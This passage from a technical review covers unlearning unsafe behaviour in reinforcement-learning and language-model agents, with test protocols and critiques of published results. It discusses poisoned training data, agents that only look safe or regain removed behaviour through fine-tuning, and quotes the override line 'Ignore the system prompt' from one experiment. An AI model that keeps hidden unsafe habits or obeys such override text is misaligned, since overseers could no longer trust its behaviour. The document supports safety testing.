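J(π) − J(π′) = Σₛ d′(s) × [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π′(s))]

J is the return, Q is the old policy's Q-value, and d′(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the edited policy, with later visits discounted. Ye and colleagues multiply both sides by 1 − γ, which turns the visits into shares of the agent's time. Each state contributes the value lost by taking the edited policy's action there, multiplied by how often the edited policy visits that state.

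The lemma reproduces the earlier results. The masked robot changes its action only at the bridge, where it gives up 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. It reaches the bridge after one move, so the discounted number of visits is 0.9 and the loss is 1.71. The robot on the long road changes its action only at the depot, where it gives up 9.0 − 8.1 = 0.9.

A small error in a frequently visited state can reduce average return more than a large error in a rare one. If an edit makes the robot's choice at the depot worse by 0.1 on every delivery, the robot loses 0.1 per delivery. Suppose the edit also makes it detour unnecessarily at a sound bridge, losing 1.9, but its first move takes it there on only one delivery in a hundred. The detour then lowers the return by 0.9 × 0.01 × 1.9, or about 0.017 per delivery. The average return would barely change even though the robot had lost the use of a bridge.

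Small errors also add up over long episodes. At γ = 0.99, discounted visits can total 100, so an agent that gives up 0.01 at every step can lose 1 in discounted return.

The lemma counts the edited policy's visits, so a retain set drawn from the old policy's visits can miss states that matter. The old robot always crossed the bridge, so a retain set drawn from its deliveries contains no stops on the long road. The edited robot makes two of its three moves from those stops, and the retain set does not protect its choices there. Ye and colleagues instead sample retained states uniformly. This covers rarely used roads, but it gives a state that the robot almost never reaches the same weight as the depot.

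### What the experiments measured

The published results use different baselines, which determine what each figure can show.

| Experiment | Baseline | Return after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, grid world, both methods | Retrained agents | Average reward in the retained environments stays between 25.075 and 25.175, similar to the baseline |
| Ye and colleagues, grid environments 18 and 19 | Agent before unlearning | Almost unchanged with poisoning, but not with the decremental method |
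| Ye and colleagues, film recommendations for the remaining users | Agent before unlearning, reward 39.9 | 38.82 with the decremental method, 37.17 with poisoning |
| Gong and colleagues, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D | Retrained agents | Differs by 2.2, 0.9 and 1.6 per cent |
| Jiang and colleagues, all 96 combinations | Poisoned policy | Higher in 60, lower in 35, the same in 1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, AntVelocity with BCQ-Lag | Poisoned policy, return 2,984.9 | Falls by 22.9 with an adaptive forget weight and by 739.1 with a fixed one |

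The figures from Gong and colleagues come closest to measuring how much performance is lost elsewhere. Their agent became safer without losing performance because it did not have to learn to move differently. That also made the test easy, and an agent that has to give up a way of moving would probably lose some performance.

Their averages also combine algorithms that respond very differently to forgetting. When they left out the second phase of TrajDeleter, the BCQ agent lost 2,271 points on Hopper after forgetting 1 per cent of the data, while the TD3PlusBC agent gained 20. They also made agents learn and forget the same trajectories up to ten times, and the average return stayed within 4 per cent of the original. However, each relearning phase lasted a million steps, long enough to repair damage from the 10,000 steps of forgetting.

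In the grid world, average reward varies little, but this can hide a larger loss in a single environment. If the average covers 19 retained environments, a change of 0.1 could come from a drop of 1.9 in one of them, nearly 8 per cent of its reward. The drops in environments 18 and 19 are losses of this kind. Ye and colleagues also tested the edited agents in five environments the agents had never seen, and performance held up.

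The recommendation results contradict the claim that poisoning does less damage, at least when damage is measured by reward. Reward for the remaining users fell by 6.8 per cent with poisoning and by 2.7 per cent with the decremental method. Reward depends on how highly users rate the films, so poisoning apparently led the agent to recommend films that they liked less. Poisoning did preserve the accuracy of their recommendations better, at 91.43 per cent compared with 90.89 for the decremental method and 91.52 before unlearning.

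### Return after Safe-RULE

Jiang and colleagues compare the repaired policy with the poisoned one, so their changes in return combine recovery from the attack, reward given up for safety and unintended loss of performance. With CPQ, the return rose in 23 of 24 combinations, largely because the poisoned agents' performance had collapsed. In one AntVelocity case, it rose from about −3,000 to 932.9. With COptiDICE, the return fell in 16 of 24 combinations. Some of that loss may be reward that the poisoned agents had earned by ignoring hazards, which a safe agent should not keep.

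Clean retrained policies would help separate these effects. Jiang and colleagues trained some, but show the results only in charts and describe the shortfall as slight. They also acknowledge that the repaired policy may not fully recover the clean policy's performance.

Their test of the forget weight, which sets how much the poisoned data counts, gives better evidence of collateral damage because it compares two versions of the same method. In the AntVelocity test with BCQ-Lag, the adaptive weight reduced the cost from 50.8 to 21.4 and the return by 0.8 per cent. A weight fixed at 1 reduced the cost slightly further, to 19.2, but reduced the return by 25 per cent. Neither version met the cost threshold of 10. The fixed weight's extra safety is too small to explain why its return was 716 points lower than the adaptive weight's, so most of that difference is probably damage that the adaptive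 weight avoids.

The pattern was common, though usually milder. Across four tasks and four algorithms, the adaptive weight gave the higher return in 14 of 16 comparisons, and the fixed weight gave the larger cost reduction in nine. Retraining the critics raised the return in ten of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five, with no consistent effect on cost.

As with cost, small differences in return may be noise. For BEAR-Lag on CarCircle with 5 per cent poison from the cost-maximising attack, the return after unlearning is 352.7 in the main results and 244.9 in the ablations, apparently with the same settings.

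Jiang and colleagues ran Safe-RULE and the cost-aware version of TrajDeleter on the same poisoned policies, so the results are directly comparable. Safe-RULE earned the higher return in 66 of 96 combinations, TrajDeleter in 26, and they tied in four. Safe-RULE's advantage comes mostly from CPQ and BEAR-Lag, where it earned more in 43 of 48 combinations.

With COptiDICE, by contrast, TrajDeleter earned more reward than Safe-RULE in 16 of 24 combinations and met the cost threshold in 19, while Safe-RULE met it in 12. Jiang and colleagues conclude that TrajDeleter performs worse overall, but a developer with a COptiDICE agent would have reason to prefer it.

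### Computing time

All three groups report large savings compared with retraining.

| Experiment | Retraining | Unlearning | Share of retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, 1 of 20 grids, decremental | 198.62 s | 18.80 s | 9.5% |
| Ye and colleagues, 10 of 100 grids, decremental | 746.25 s | 64.83 s | 8.7% |
| Gong and colleagues, Hopper | 200.4 min | 3.4 min | 1.7% |
| Gong and colleagues, Half-Cheetah | 223.4 min | 3.2 min | 1.4% |
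| Jiang and colleagues, PointGoal | 132.0 min | 5.5 min | 4.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues, CarCircle | 276.1 min | 9.2 min | 3.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, AntVelocity | 252.4 min | 7.3 min | 2.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, PointPush | 212.3 min | 6.3 min | 3.0% |

Running times can be compared only within one group's experiments, because the tasks, networks and hardware differ between groups. Jiang and colleagues timed TrajDeleter on their own machine, where it took 3.1 minutes on PointGoal, compared with 5.5 for Safe-RULE. Their timings all use CPQ, so they don't show how long the other three algorithms take. Ye and colleagues saved time in the grid world because they fine-tuned on about a tenth of the samples that retraining used.

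Gong and colleagues give two different retraining times for Walker2D, 199.4 minutes in their table and 100.4 in their text. The table's figure better fits their overall claim of 1.5 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues give two different numbers of retraining steps. They say the clean policies were trained for 10 million steps, the figure in the first section, but their experimental settings give 1 million for every policy. Unlearning takes 5,000 steps, which is 0.05 per cent of the larger number or 0.5 per cent of the smaller.

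The timings fit 1 million retraining steps better than 10 million. On PointGoal, each unlearning step took about 0.066 seconds. A retraining step would have taken 0.008 seconds with 1 million steps or 0.0008 seconds with 10 million, so an unlearning step was either 8 or 83 times slower. Each unlearning step processes both a clean batch and a poisoned batch, which might double the time. Fixed overhead, such as loading the data and testing the agent, could account for the rest of an eightfold gap but hardly for an 83-fold one. The measured times are therefore a better guide to the saving than the ratio of steps.

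These times exclude the search for good settings. In Safe-RULE, the best percentile for the reward critic's reference value varied with the task and the algorithm. For CPQ on PointGoal, the return was 9.4 at the lowest setting, 12.6 at the middle one and 0.1 at the highest. Trying all three would take about 16.5 minutes, an eighth of the time for retraining. But choosing among them requires running the agent, which developers without the training environment can't do.

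Nguyen-Tang and Arora's exact deletion procedure causes no collateral damage by the retraining standard. But as explained in an earlier section, the agent earns less reward during training, even if no one ever requests a deletion, and the time a deletion takes doesn't reflect this loss.

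## How can one tell that the behaviour is gone?

A good return after unlearning doesn't show that the unsafe action is gone, because the agent may only look safe, as the bridge robot does with a penalty between 1 and 1.9. Researchers have designed several tests for unlearning in agents, but most come from privacy research and are meant to detect traces of deleted data. A developer who cares about safety has to test the agent's behaviour directly, including in states that it rarely reaches.

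### The truth ratio

Ye and colleagues measure forgetting by how often the agent still picks good actions in the environment it should have forgotten. Their *cumulative truth ratio* is

R = Σₛ (average of π(a|s) over the wrong actions) / Σₛ π(a\*|s)

The sums run over the states on a trajectory through that environment. π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and a\* is the correct action, the one that brings the agent closest to its target. An agent that always picks the correct action scores 0, and one that picks at random scores 1.

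By this definition, crossing is the correct action at the weak bridge, because it is the quickest way to the goal. The softmax robot crosses 87 per cent of the time, so its ratio there is 0.13 / 0.87 = 0.15. After a penalty of 6.5 it crosses 1 per cent of the time, and the ratio rises to 99. The higher ratio goes with safer behaviour here only because the robot's one alternative to crossing is the detour. If the robot could also drive off the edge of the bridge, that would count as a second wrong action, and the ratio would be the same whether it drove off or took the detour.

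A tester could redefine the correct action as the safe one, but summing over a whole trajectory still hides a single bad move. Suppose a delivery takes fifty moves, with four possible actions at each. At 49 of them, the agent picks the safe action 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time. At the remaining move, it always takes a forbidden action. The agent's ratio is 0.017, and correcting the dangerous move lowers it only to 0.010.

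To decide whether an agent has forgotten enough, Ye and colleagues compute the ratio after each step of the trajectory and compare these values with those from a "retained" agent. They use the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two curves, each showing the share of one agent's values below each level. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of values came from the same distribution. Ye and colleagues treat a high p-value as a sign of strong forgetting. With both of their methods, the agent scored higher after unlearning than before, although the score for environment poisoning fluctuated during the process.

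A high p-value can also result from too little data. With 20 values per agent, about the number of steps the agent took in the grid world before unlearning, the gap has to exceed roughly 0.43 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The test also assumes that the values are independent, but they overlap, since the ratio after eleven steps includes the first ten.

The choice of comparison agent matters more. Ye and colleagues expect an agent that never saw the environment to have a high ratio, but the agent they retrained without it did almost as well there as before. Matching that agent would therefore require a low ratio, while matching their other baseline, which reversed the learning loss, would require a high one. They call both baselines "retained" and don't specify which one the test uses.

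### Reconstructing the environment from behaviour

In *environment inference*, an observer watches the agent and tries to work out the layout of its environment. Ye and colleagues do this with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random guesses about where each move leads and scores them by how well they explain the agent's behaviour. It then combines parts of the better guesses, makes small random changes and repeats the process. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best guess.

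On a 5 × 5 grid, the algorithm's reconstruction of the layout had 12 of 25 entries wrong before unlearning and 20 wrong after. Ye and colleagues wanted to compare the agent before and after unlearning, so these figures don't measure what a determined attacker could find. Ye and colleagues also don't report how much of the grid a blind guess would get right.

An agent that reliably took the worst possible action would also reveal the layout, because an observer who knew this could reverse its choices. Ye and colleagues argue that the randomness in their methods prevents this attack, but they report no test with an observer who tries it.

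A successful safety repair would fail this test. A robot that takes the long road from the depot and the detour from the bridge is acting purposefully, so an observer can learn the layout by watching it and may even guess that something is wrong with the bridge. A robot that wanders at random passes, even though this kind of forgetting tripled the collisions in the aircraft-landing experiment.

### Comparing an agent with its shadows

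Another group of tests looks for the influence of particular training data. Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ORL-AUDITOR*, designed one for offline agents, with the misuse of published datasets in mind. *ORL-AUDITOR* treats cumulative rewards as a fingerprint that distinguishes agents trained on a given dataset from others. As Gong and colleagues describe it, the audit of one trajectory has three steps:

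1. Give the agent each state on the trajectory, note the action it chooses, and have the critic estimate the value of that action. The result is a list of values.
2. Make the same list for several *shadow agents*, which the auditor has trained on data that includes the trajectory.
3. Compare the lists. If the agent's list resembles those of the shadow agents, conclude that the trajectory was in its training data.

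Training many shadow agents from scratch is slow, so Gong and colleagues' own tool, TrajAuditor, makes five by training copies of the original agent for 5,000 more steps each on the full dataset. It also adds small random noise to the states in four rounds, which gives 20 lists for each trajectory. It averages these lists and measures each one's distance from the average. If the edited agent's list is an outlier, the tool reports that the trajectory no longer influences the agent.

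To check the tool, Gong and colleagues applied it to agents that they had retrained without 1 to 15 per cent of the data, so they knew which trajectories each agent had been trained on. On average, 98.9 per cent of the trajectories it flagged were in the training data (its *precision*), and it flagged 80.3 per cent of the trajectories in that data (its *recall*). They suggest that it misses some because offline algorithms often overestimate values. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.88 on Hopper, 0.87 on Half-Cheetah and 0.88 on Walker2D.

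Those F1 scores are less impressive than they look. If the test trajectories had the same proportions as the dataset, 85 to 99 per cent of them were in the training data, and a tool that flagged every trajectory as training data would have scored between 0.92 and 0.99. The false-alarm rate is more informative. In each of the 36 settings with 1 or 5 per cent of the data removed, the tool flagged at most 9.8 per cent of the trajectories that the retrained agents had never seen.

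Gong and colleagues also compared TrajAuditor with a version that lacks the fine-tuning and the noise, which they regard as equivalent to its predecessor, ORL-Auditor. They report that TrajAuditor takes 97.8 per cent less computing time and has an F1 score 0.08 higher.

The audit has a weakness as a test of TrajDeleter, because TrajDeleter's forgetting phase lowers the same values that the audit compares. Those values can change while other influences of the data remain. In 13 of the 36 settings, the auditing tool flagged fewer trajectories after TrajDeleter than after retraining. The differences are small and may be noise, but TrajDeleter could also have pushed the values further than retraining without the data would. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that poor performance on a trajectory doesn't prove that the agent has forgotten it, and that their results depend on the tool's accuracy.

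### Why a clean audit doesn't make a robot safe

These tests measure whether data left a trace in the policy, but a policy can behave unsafely with or without such a trace. If the developer deletes one of the bridge robot's 100 recorded crossings and retrains it, the robot still crosses, even though an accurate audit finds no trace of the deleted crossing. If the developer instead keeps the whole log and adds a large enough penalty for crossing, the robot detours, but the audit may still find traces of every crossing.

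Habits that an agent learned from many sources may be the hardest to trace. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studied language models that learn from automatically checked answers. When practising some problems also improved the models on others, it was harder to tell which problems they had practised. In tests with only one shadow model, detectors tuned on these harder cases also worked fairly well on easier ones, but the reverse was much less reliable. If control policies behave similarly, a shortcut that the warehouse robot learned at dozens of sites would be hard to trace to any one of them.

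Gong and colleagues found a related problem with a simpler audit based on the critic's prediction errors. The errors were almost the same for trajectories inside and outside the training data when one policy had produced both sets, but differed clearly when an expert policy had produced one set and a mediocre policy the other. A tester who relied on these errors could mistake a difference between policies for evidence of which trajectories were in the training data.

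### Counting violations

The most direct safety test is to run the edited agent many times and count violations. If the agent breaks the rule in a fraction p of episodes, the probability of seeing n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on p after n clean episodes:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n. The last column of the table gives the chance that the test never reaches a state that occurs in one episode in 10,000.

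| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Chance of missing the rare state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 5% |

A crossing rate of 0.3 per cent may be far too high, because a robot that makes 50,000 deliveries could cross the weak bridge 150 times a year. The softmax robot with a penalty of 6.5 crosses on about 0.3 per cent of its deliveries, so about one in twenty runs of 1,000 deliveries would include no crossings.

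The bound only holds if the episodes are independent and start the same way as real ones, and if the developer didn't choose the policy by its result on the same test. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs, each of which leaves a violation rate of 0.3 per cent, and keeps any that completes a thousand episodes without a violation. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The developer should therefore test the chosen repair again on new episodes.

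Published results often don't allow this calculation. Gong and colleagues ran 100 test trajectories per agent but report the return, which doesn't show how often a particular action occurred. Jiang and colleagues report a cost of 0.0 for several repaired CPQ agents but don't state how many test episodes they ran, so a reader can't tell whether a cost of zero rules out a violation rate of 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

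### Starting in the dangerous state

Testers can avoid waiting for a rare event by starting the agent in the dangerous state. If a robot starts at the bridge a thousand times and never crosses, the upper bound on its crossing rate is 0.3 per cent *per visit to the bridge*. If it reaches the bridge on one delivery in 10,000, it crosses on at most 3 deliveries in 10 million. It would take about 10 million ordinary deliveries to establish the same bound.

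The calculation depends on an estimate of how often the robot reaches the bridge, and a road closure could change that frequency overnight. The bound per visit still holds after a closure as long as the robot behaves the same way at the bridge, so it is more useful to a developer who doesn't know what conditions the robot will meet.

A tester with access to the network can often skip the sampling. If the policy outputs probabilities, the tester can read the probability of crossing in a given state directly. If the agent is greedy, the tester can compare its Q-values and see, without running a single delivery, that it still crosses after a penalty of 1.5. The comparison also gives the safety margin, which is 0.1 when the developer lowers the crossing's value to 8.0.

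The original policy is usually the best source of starting states for the tests. The developer can run it before the repair and record every state where it takes the unsafe action to get a first list. Testing small variations of those states, such as a different load or time of day, shows whether the repair depends on such details. If the policy was trained on poisoned data, the list should include the poisoned states. If the agent has a memory, the developer also has to replay the moves that lead up to each state, because the agent's choice may depend on them.

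Any safety filter should be off during these tests, provided they take place in a simulator. Otherwise the tester measures the filter.

### Searching for failures and proving there are none

A tester can't list every dangerous state by hand, but a counterexample search, like the one in counterexample-guided repair, can add to the list. It usually finds failures faster than random testing. A search that finds none may still have missed some, and it gives no statistical bound on the failure rate because it doesn't sample episodes as often as they really occur.

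Formal verification can rule out failures entirely. For the bridge robot, a proof might show that the detour has a higher Q-value than crossing for every possible sensor reading at the bridge. Unlike a sampling bound, the proof would also cover readings that no test produced. If the Q-values are stored in a small table, the tester can check every entry.

Proofs quickly become harder as networks grow. The network that Ye and colleagues used in their grid world has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. If each neuron is either off or passes its signal on, as is common, these 96 neurons have up to 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, on-off combinations. Each combination is easy to check because the network is linear within it, and a good verifier rules out large groups of combinations at once. But in the worst case the work doubles with every added neuron. To prove a claim about 20 moves, the verifier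 has to consider 20 copies of the network, with 1,920 neurons in total, as well as a model of how the environment responds.

Stating the claim to be proved can be just as hard. A developer can specify a range for each of 10 sensor readings, but in Ye and colleagues' household and maze tasks the agent sees an image of 140 × 120 pixels, and nobody can write a formula for all the images that show a weak bridge. A proof for such an agent would typically cover only small changes to particular images. It would also hold only for the current weights, so any further training would require a new proof.

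### Training a little further

An agent may pass all of these tests and still resume the unsafe action after a little more training. To test for this, the developer can train a copy of the repaired policy on the original reward in a simulator and count the updates until the unsafe action returns.

The count is hard to interpret without a control, because even a robot that has never crossed will learn to cross if it explores enough, as long as the reward for crossing is 10. A robot that never had the habit is a useful control for the repaired one. In the table, the detour is worth 8.1 and each crossing moves the value of crossing a tenth of the way to 10.

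| Greedy robot | 1,000 deliveries from the depot | Start at the bridge, no filter | Crossings until the habit returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | No crossing | Crosses | Already present |
| Trained further under a filter | No crossing | Crosses | Already present |
| Crossing value lowered to 8.0 | No crossing | Detours | 1 |
| Crossing value lowered to 3.5 | No crossing | Detours | 12 |
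| Control, crossing value starts at 0 | No crossing | Detours | 16 |

All five robots have the same record on ordinary deliveries. Starting them at the bridge distinguishes the first two from the other three, and only further training distinguishes the third from the fourth.

A robot can also relearn more slowly than the control. If the developer lowers the crossing value to −10, the habit takes 23 crossings to return. This difference is a trace of the unlearning by the retraining standard, but it is an advantage for safety. If the robot uses a neural network, however, a cut this large is more likely to affect how it treats sound bridges.

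The developer should run a second version of the test in which the copy practises only its ordinary tasks and never crosses the bridge, because a neural network can lose the correction this way. After each round of practice, the tester starts the copy at the bridge and checks its choice.

None of the three main unlearning studies measured how quickly a removed behaviour comes back. Gong and colleagues came closest, with repeated rounds of learning and forgetting, but they report only the agent's return. Running TrajAuditor every few thousand steps during relearning would have shown how fast the influence came back. Ye and colleagues suggest that an agent can regain a forgotten environment by fine-tuning on it as if it were new, but they give no timing. Jiang and colleagues report no further training after their 5,000 unlearning steps. There is evidence that relearning can be fast in language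 models.

### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these tests for a developer who has a simulator. It starts with the checks that take the fewest resources, and most weak repairs should fail early.

1. **Set the criteria first.** List the unsafe state-action pairs, the highest acceptable violation rate per visit and per episode, and the largest acceptable loss of return. Freeze the policy and switch off any filter.
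2. **Read the policy.** In every listed state, and in slightly altered versions of it, record the probability of the unsafe action or the gap between its Q-value and that of the best safe action.
3. **Start in the listed states.** Run 3,000 episodes from each kind of dangerous state. If none contains a violation, the upper bound is 0.1 per cent per visit.
4. **Run ordinary episodes.** Use the real distribution of starting states, and choose the number from the violation rate set in step 1. Record the return as well, together with that of the best safe policy if it is known.
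5. **Search, then prove what is provable.** Run a counterexample search for a fixed time. Where the network is small and the developer can describe the dangerous states precisely, try a verifier.
6. **Train copies further.** Give one copy the original reward and another only its ordinary tasks, for at least as many steps as the unlearning took. Compare the first with a control that never had the habit.
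7. **Audit the data separately.** If someone has also asked for their data to be deleted, use a tool such as TrajAuditor, and don't count its result as evidence of safety.

If the policy fails at any step, the developer adds the failure to the list from step 1, repairs the policy and starts again with new episodes. Reusing the old episodes would test the repair on cases the developer has already corrected.

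## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

The training methods carry over, because a language-model agent is also a policy. Unsafe behaviour is harder to specify and check, however, because an agent that acts through text can reach the same harmful result in many ways. Most published work is about making language models forget facts or particular recorded runs, and further training often brings the facts back.

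### A language model as a policy

A language-model agent receives a task in words and acts by writing text, such as a search query, a command or a click. Software carries out the action and returns the result as text. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, write the policy as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of action aₜ given the history hₜ. The history, which contains every observation and action so far, takes the place of the state. The reward often arrives only when the task ends.

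The bridge robot's behaviour depended on four Q-values. In one kitchen in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent has 22 options for its first move. If every later move had as many, there would be about 27 trillion possible ten-move sequences, and an agent that writes free text has no fixed list of options. A developer therefore can't list the unsafe state-action pairs in a small table.

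Whether an action is unsafe can also depend on the history. Shi and Wang imagine a poisoned training run in which the agent puts an alarm clock on a desk but starts a microwave on the way. The run still earns full reward because the task succeeds. The agent may later start the microwave while carrying an egg to a desk because the situation looks similar. Banning the microwave would stop the agent from heating food, so they treat the whole trajectory as the smallest unit worth forgetting.

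### Reinforcement learning as the tool

Ye and colleagues used "reinforcement unlearning" to mean making a reinforcement-learning agent forget an environment. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) and *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) use the term for a different task, which is using reinforcement learning to make a language model forget a topic, such as the writer Stephen King.

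Both can use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several of a model's answers to the same question. Zaradoukas and colleagues give an answer a reward of 1 if it contains none of about 50 names and phrases linked to the topic, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one receives a reward of 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so that answer scores +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes that answer more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

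Zhang and colleagues reward the model for refusing questions about the topic to be forgotten and for answering similar questions about someone else, such as J. K. Rowling. With GRPO, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 76.9 to 27.7 per cent on forgotten topics and from 87.6 to 73.7 per cent on neighbouring topics. When they replaced the Rowling-style questions with questions about another forgotten topic, the neighbouring score dropped to 23.6 per cent because the model refused far too much. As with the sound and weak bridges, the retain set has to include the cases that are easiest to confuse with the forbidden one.

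GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If an agent takes an unsafe action in 99 per cent of its runs, about 96 per cent of groups of four contain only unsafe runs. Every run in those groups gets the same reward, so they don't change the policy. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with refusals, which models rarely produce unprompted. Without an initial stage that taught the model to refuse, its score on the topics it was meant to forget stayed at 71.4. The problem also occurs when the unsafe action becomes rare. Once it is down to 1 per cent of runs, 96 per cent of groups don't contain it, and the pressure against it almost disappears.

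A more detailed reward helps when answers differ in how bad they are. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) lowers the reward with each forbidden mention, so an answer with one mention scores higher than an answer with four. It reports similar forgetting in as little as a third of the time. However, both versions of the reward depend only on the words in the answer. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci acknowledge that it is unclear whether their method erases knowledge or only makes it difficult to retrieve.

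### Forgetting a recorded run

Shi and Wang's method, GiRPO, gets around the lack of differences by adding the unwanted trajectory to the group as if the agent had just produced it. It works in four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task several times, and each attempt receives its normal reward.
2. The method adds the trajectory to forget, with a reward slightly below the worst attempt.
3. It computes the average and standard deviation from the real attempts alone.
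4. It scores the added trajectory against those figures and limits how negative the score can be.

Suppose four attempts each earn 10 and the added trajectory gets 9.9. Ordinary GRPO would score the attempts +0.5 each and the added trajectory −2.0, so training would reinforce all four attempts only because the group included something worse. With a limit of 0.1, GiRPO scores the attempts 0 and the added trajectory −0.1. GiRPO makes the recorded actions less likely, whereas TrajDeleter lowers the value of whatever the policy does in the listed states.

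Shi and Wang tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and a 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop. *Exact match* is the share of new runs that repeat the forgotten run action for action. *Judged similarity* is another language model's rating of how similar the two runs' strategies are. The table shows percentages before and after unlearning.

| Tasks with runs to forget | Exact match | Judged similarity | Success on these tasks | Success on other tasks |
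|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, cleaning | 33.9 → 1.4 | 83.0 → 60.5 | 91.5 → 88.4 | 87.3 → 88.5 |
| ALFWorld, heating | 26.6 → 3.7 | 79.2 → 60.3 | 91.1 → 87.6 | 87.6 → 87.1 |
| ALFWorld, cooling | 19.7 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 61.7 | 83.7 → 86.5 | 88.8 → 88.8 |
| ALFWorld, 100 mixed tasks | 19.0 → 6.7 | 75.4 → 70.4 | 82.0 → 87.0 | 88.2 → 88.6 |
| WebShop, 100 tasks | 19.4 → 3.9 | 86.5 → 79.5 | 68.1 → 76.2 | 63.6 → 66.6 |

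GiRPO hardly reduced success and did much better than gradient ascent, which reverses the usual learning step on the unwanted runs. Gradient ascent cut exact match on the cleaning tasks to 0.2 per cent, but it also cut success on them to 0.9 per cent. Only part of GiRPO's fall in exact match comes from forgetting, because almost any change to the agent makes a word-for-word repeat less likely. Ordinary GRPO on the other tasks, with no signal to forget anything, lowered exact match on the cleaning tasks from 33.9 to 23.4 per cent.

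Shi and Wang also tried describing the forbidden run in the agent's instructions without changing its weights. Exact match on the cleaning tasks fell only to 29.4 per cent, and adding the line "Ignore the system prompt" to the task raised it to 31.2 per cent.

### The same action by another route

Shi and Wang's experiment shows that an agent can stop repeating a recorded run, but it doesn't measure whether the agent stops taking dangerous actions. An agent that no longer repeats a run may still take the unsafe action. The runs they made the agent forget also appear to be ordinary ones. For the cleaning tasks, they used one recorded run from each of 650 tasks, and 595 of these runs had completed the task.

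Two published runs of the alarm-clock task come from before and after unlearning. In one, the agent goes straight to a dresser, takes the clock and puts it on the desk. In the other, it opens an empty drawer first and then does the same. The runs differ, but if taking the clock were the forbidden action, the agent would have done it both times.

GiRPO's training discards any new attempt identical to the forgotten trajectory and gives every other attempt its normal reward. An attempt that opens a drawer and then takes the forbidden action therefore counts as a success. Opening the drawer also changes the history for every later step, so the penalty on the recorded action affects the new run only as far as the network generalises to that new history.

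The method could fail on the bridge robot in the same way. Suppose the robot forgets "short road, then cross" but can wait at the depot for one move. If it waits, takes the short road and crosses, it earns 8.1, as much as on the long road. Its exact match is zero, but it still crosses the bridge.

The measurements would also miss the danger in Shi and Wang's own example. They compare new runs with the forgotten one only on the task it came from, so they would not detect the agent starting a microwave while carrying an egg in a different task. Shi and Wang also sampled only five runs per task. If none of the five matches the forgotten run, the agent could still repeat it up to 45 per cent of the time, by the sampling bound in the previous section.

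A developer who wants to prevent an action has to check for its result in every task. An agent could delete a database with a command, with its own script, or by overwriting the file with an empty one. Checking whether the database still exists after the run would detect all three. The developer could then give a low reward to any run that fails the check, and GRPO would make those runs less likely however the agent deleted the database. This would not teach the agent about harm that the check misses.

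### Memory and tools

Many agents save notes between tasks or look things up, so their behaviour doesn't depend on the weights alone. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearning in the weights survives when an agent can do both. The unlearning removed facts rather than behaviour. The model had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors and had to forget those about ten of them. The table gives the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, in per cent, for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The unlearning method, KL minimisation, raises the model's error on the forgotten authors while keeping its predictions about the others close to the original.

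| Qwen3-8B | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| After unlearning, weights only | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| With memory | 30.1 | 48.8 |
| With search | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| With memory and search | 36.9 | 63.0 |

This method had the lowest score on forgotten authors when the researchers tested the weights alone, but the highest of the three methods they compared on this model when the agent had memory and search. The ranking from the weights alone therefore did not predict the ranking of complete agents.

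The cause is less certain. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restored access to the forgotten facts, but they note beside their overview diagram that the memory and search stores hold no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the facts can't have come from those stores. Notes about other authors may instead have helped the model phrase its answers more like the reference answers, which would raise a score based on shared words.

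Low scores can also mislead. After unlearning with a different method, the same model with a search tool scored only 4.1 per cent on the forgotten authors, but 58 per cent of its answers were blank. The agent had stopped working properly, so the score is weak evidence of what it had forgotten.

Saved notes matter most for unsafe behaviour. Even if an agent's weights no longer favour a shortcut, it may still follow one described in its old notes. The policy acts on a history that includes these notes, so a test of the repaired agent should include the memory and tools it will have when deployed.

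### Does forgotten material come back?

*Fine-tuning* a model means training it further, usually on a small dataset. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used it to test whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They divided the facts to forget into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some would not help in guessing the rest. After unlearning all five groups, they fine-tuned the model on four and tested it on the fifth. A model that had lost the facts could not recover the fifth group this way. For facts learned in the original training, the models recovered at least 88 per cent of their earlier accuracy. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that fine-tuning on ordinary web text could have the same effect, in most cases within 100 training steps.

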